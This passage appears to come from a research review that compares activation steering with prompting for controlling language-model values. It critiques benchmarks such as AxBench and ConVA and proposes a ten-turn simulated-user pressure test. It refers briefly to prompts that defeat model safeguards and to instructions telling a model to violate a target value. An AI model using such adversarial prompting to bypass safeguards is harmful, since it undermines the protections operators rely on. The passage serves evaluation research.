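The results come mainly from models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and prompting may have a larger advantage on models that follow instructions better. AxBench covers only English, as *CLaS-Bench* (2026) points out, and SteerEval tests one target at a time. The value-profile study steers toward two values with equal strength, so it can't show whether adjusting the steering strengths controls their balance better than describing that balance in a prompt. It also measures whether advice matches a profile, not whether the user found it more helpful.

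The most important omission from these studies is a test of prompts under pressure. Wu and colleagues cite prompts that defeat a model's safeguards as a reason to look beyond prompting, but their benchmark gives the model one harmless instruction and at most 128 tokens to answer. Xu and colleagues test single questions and list longer conversations as future work. In the value-profile study, the model gives two to four sentences of advice and the user never replies. These conditions favour prompting, because no user argues against the prompt and the exchanges are too short for its effect to weaken.

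ConVA comes closer, because its tests included prompts that told the model to violate the target value. But an opposing instruction in a single prompt is different from a user who objects to every answer, and the researchers didn't run the same test on a strong prompt used instead of steering. These comparisons therefore don't show whether steering holds up better than prompting, which would be one of the main reasons to use it.

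A direct test could start by adjusting a prompt and a steering vector so that each makes 80% of the career answers put security first. A simulated user would then argue for the start-up over ten turns, and the researchers would count how often the advice changed. They would also need conversations in which the user gives a good reason to take the risk, such as two years of savings. Otherwise, a method that keeps the advice just as cautious despite such a reason would count as resistant to pressure, even though its advice would be worse.
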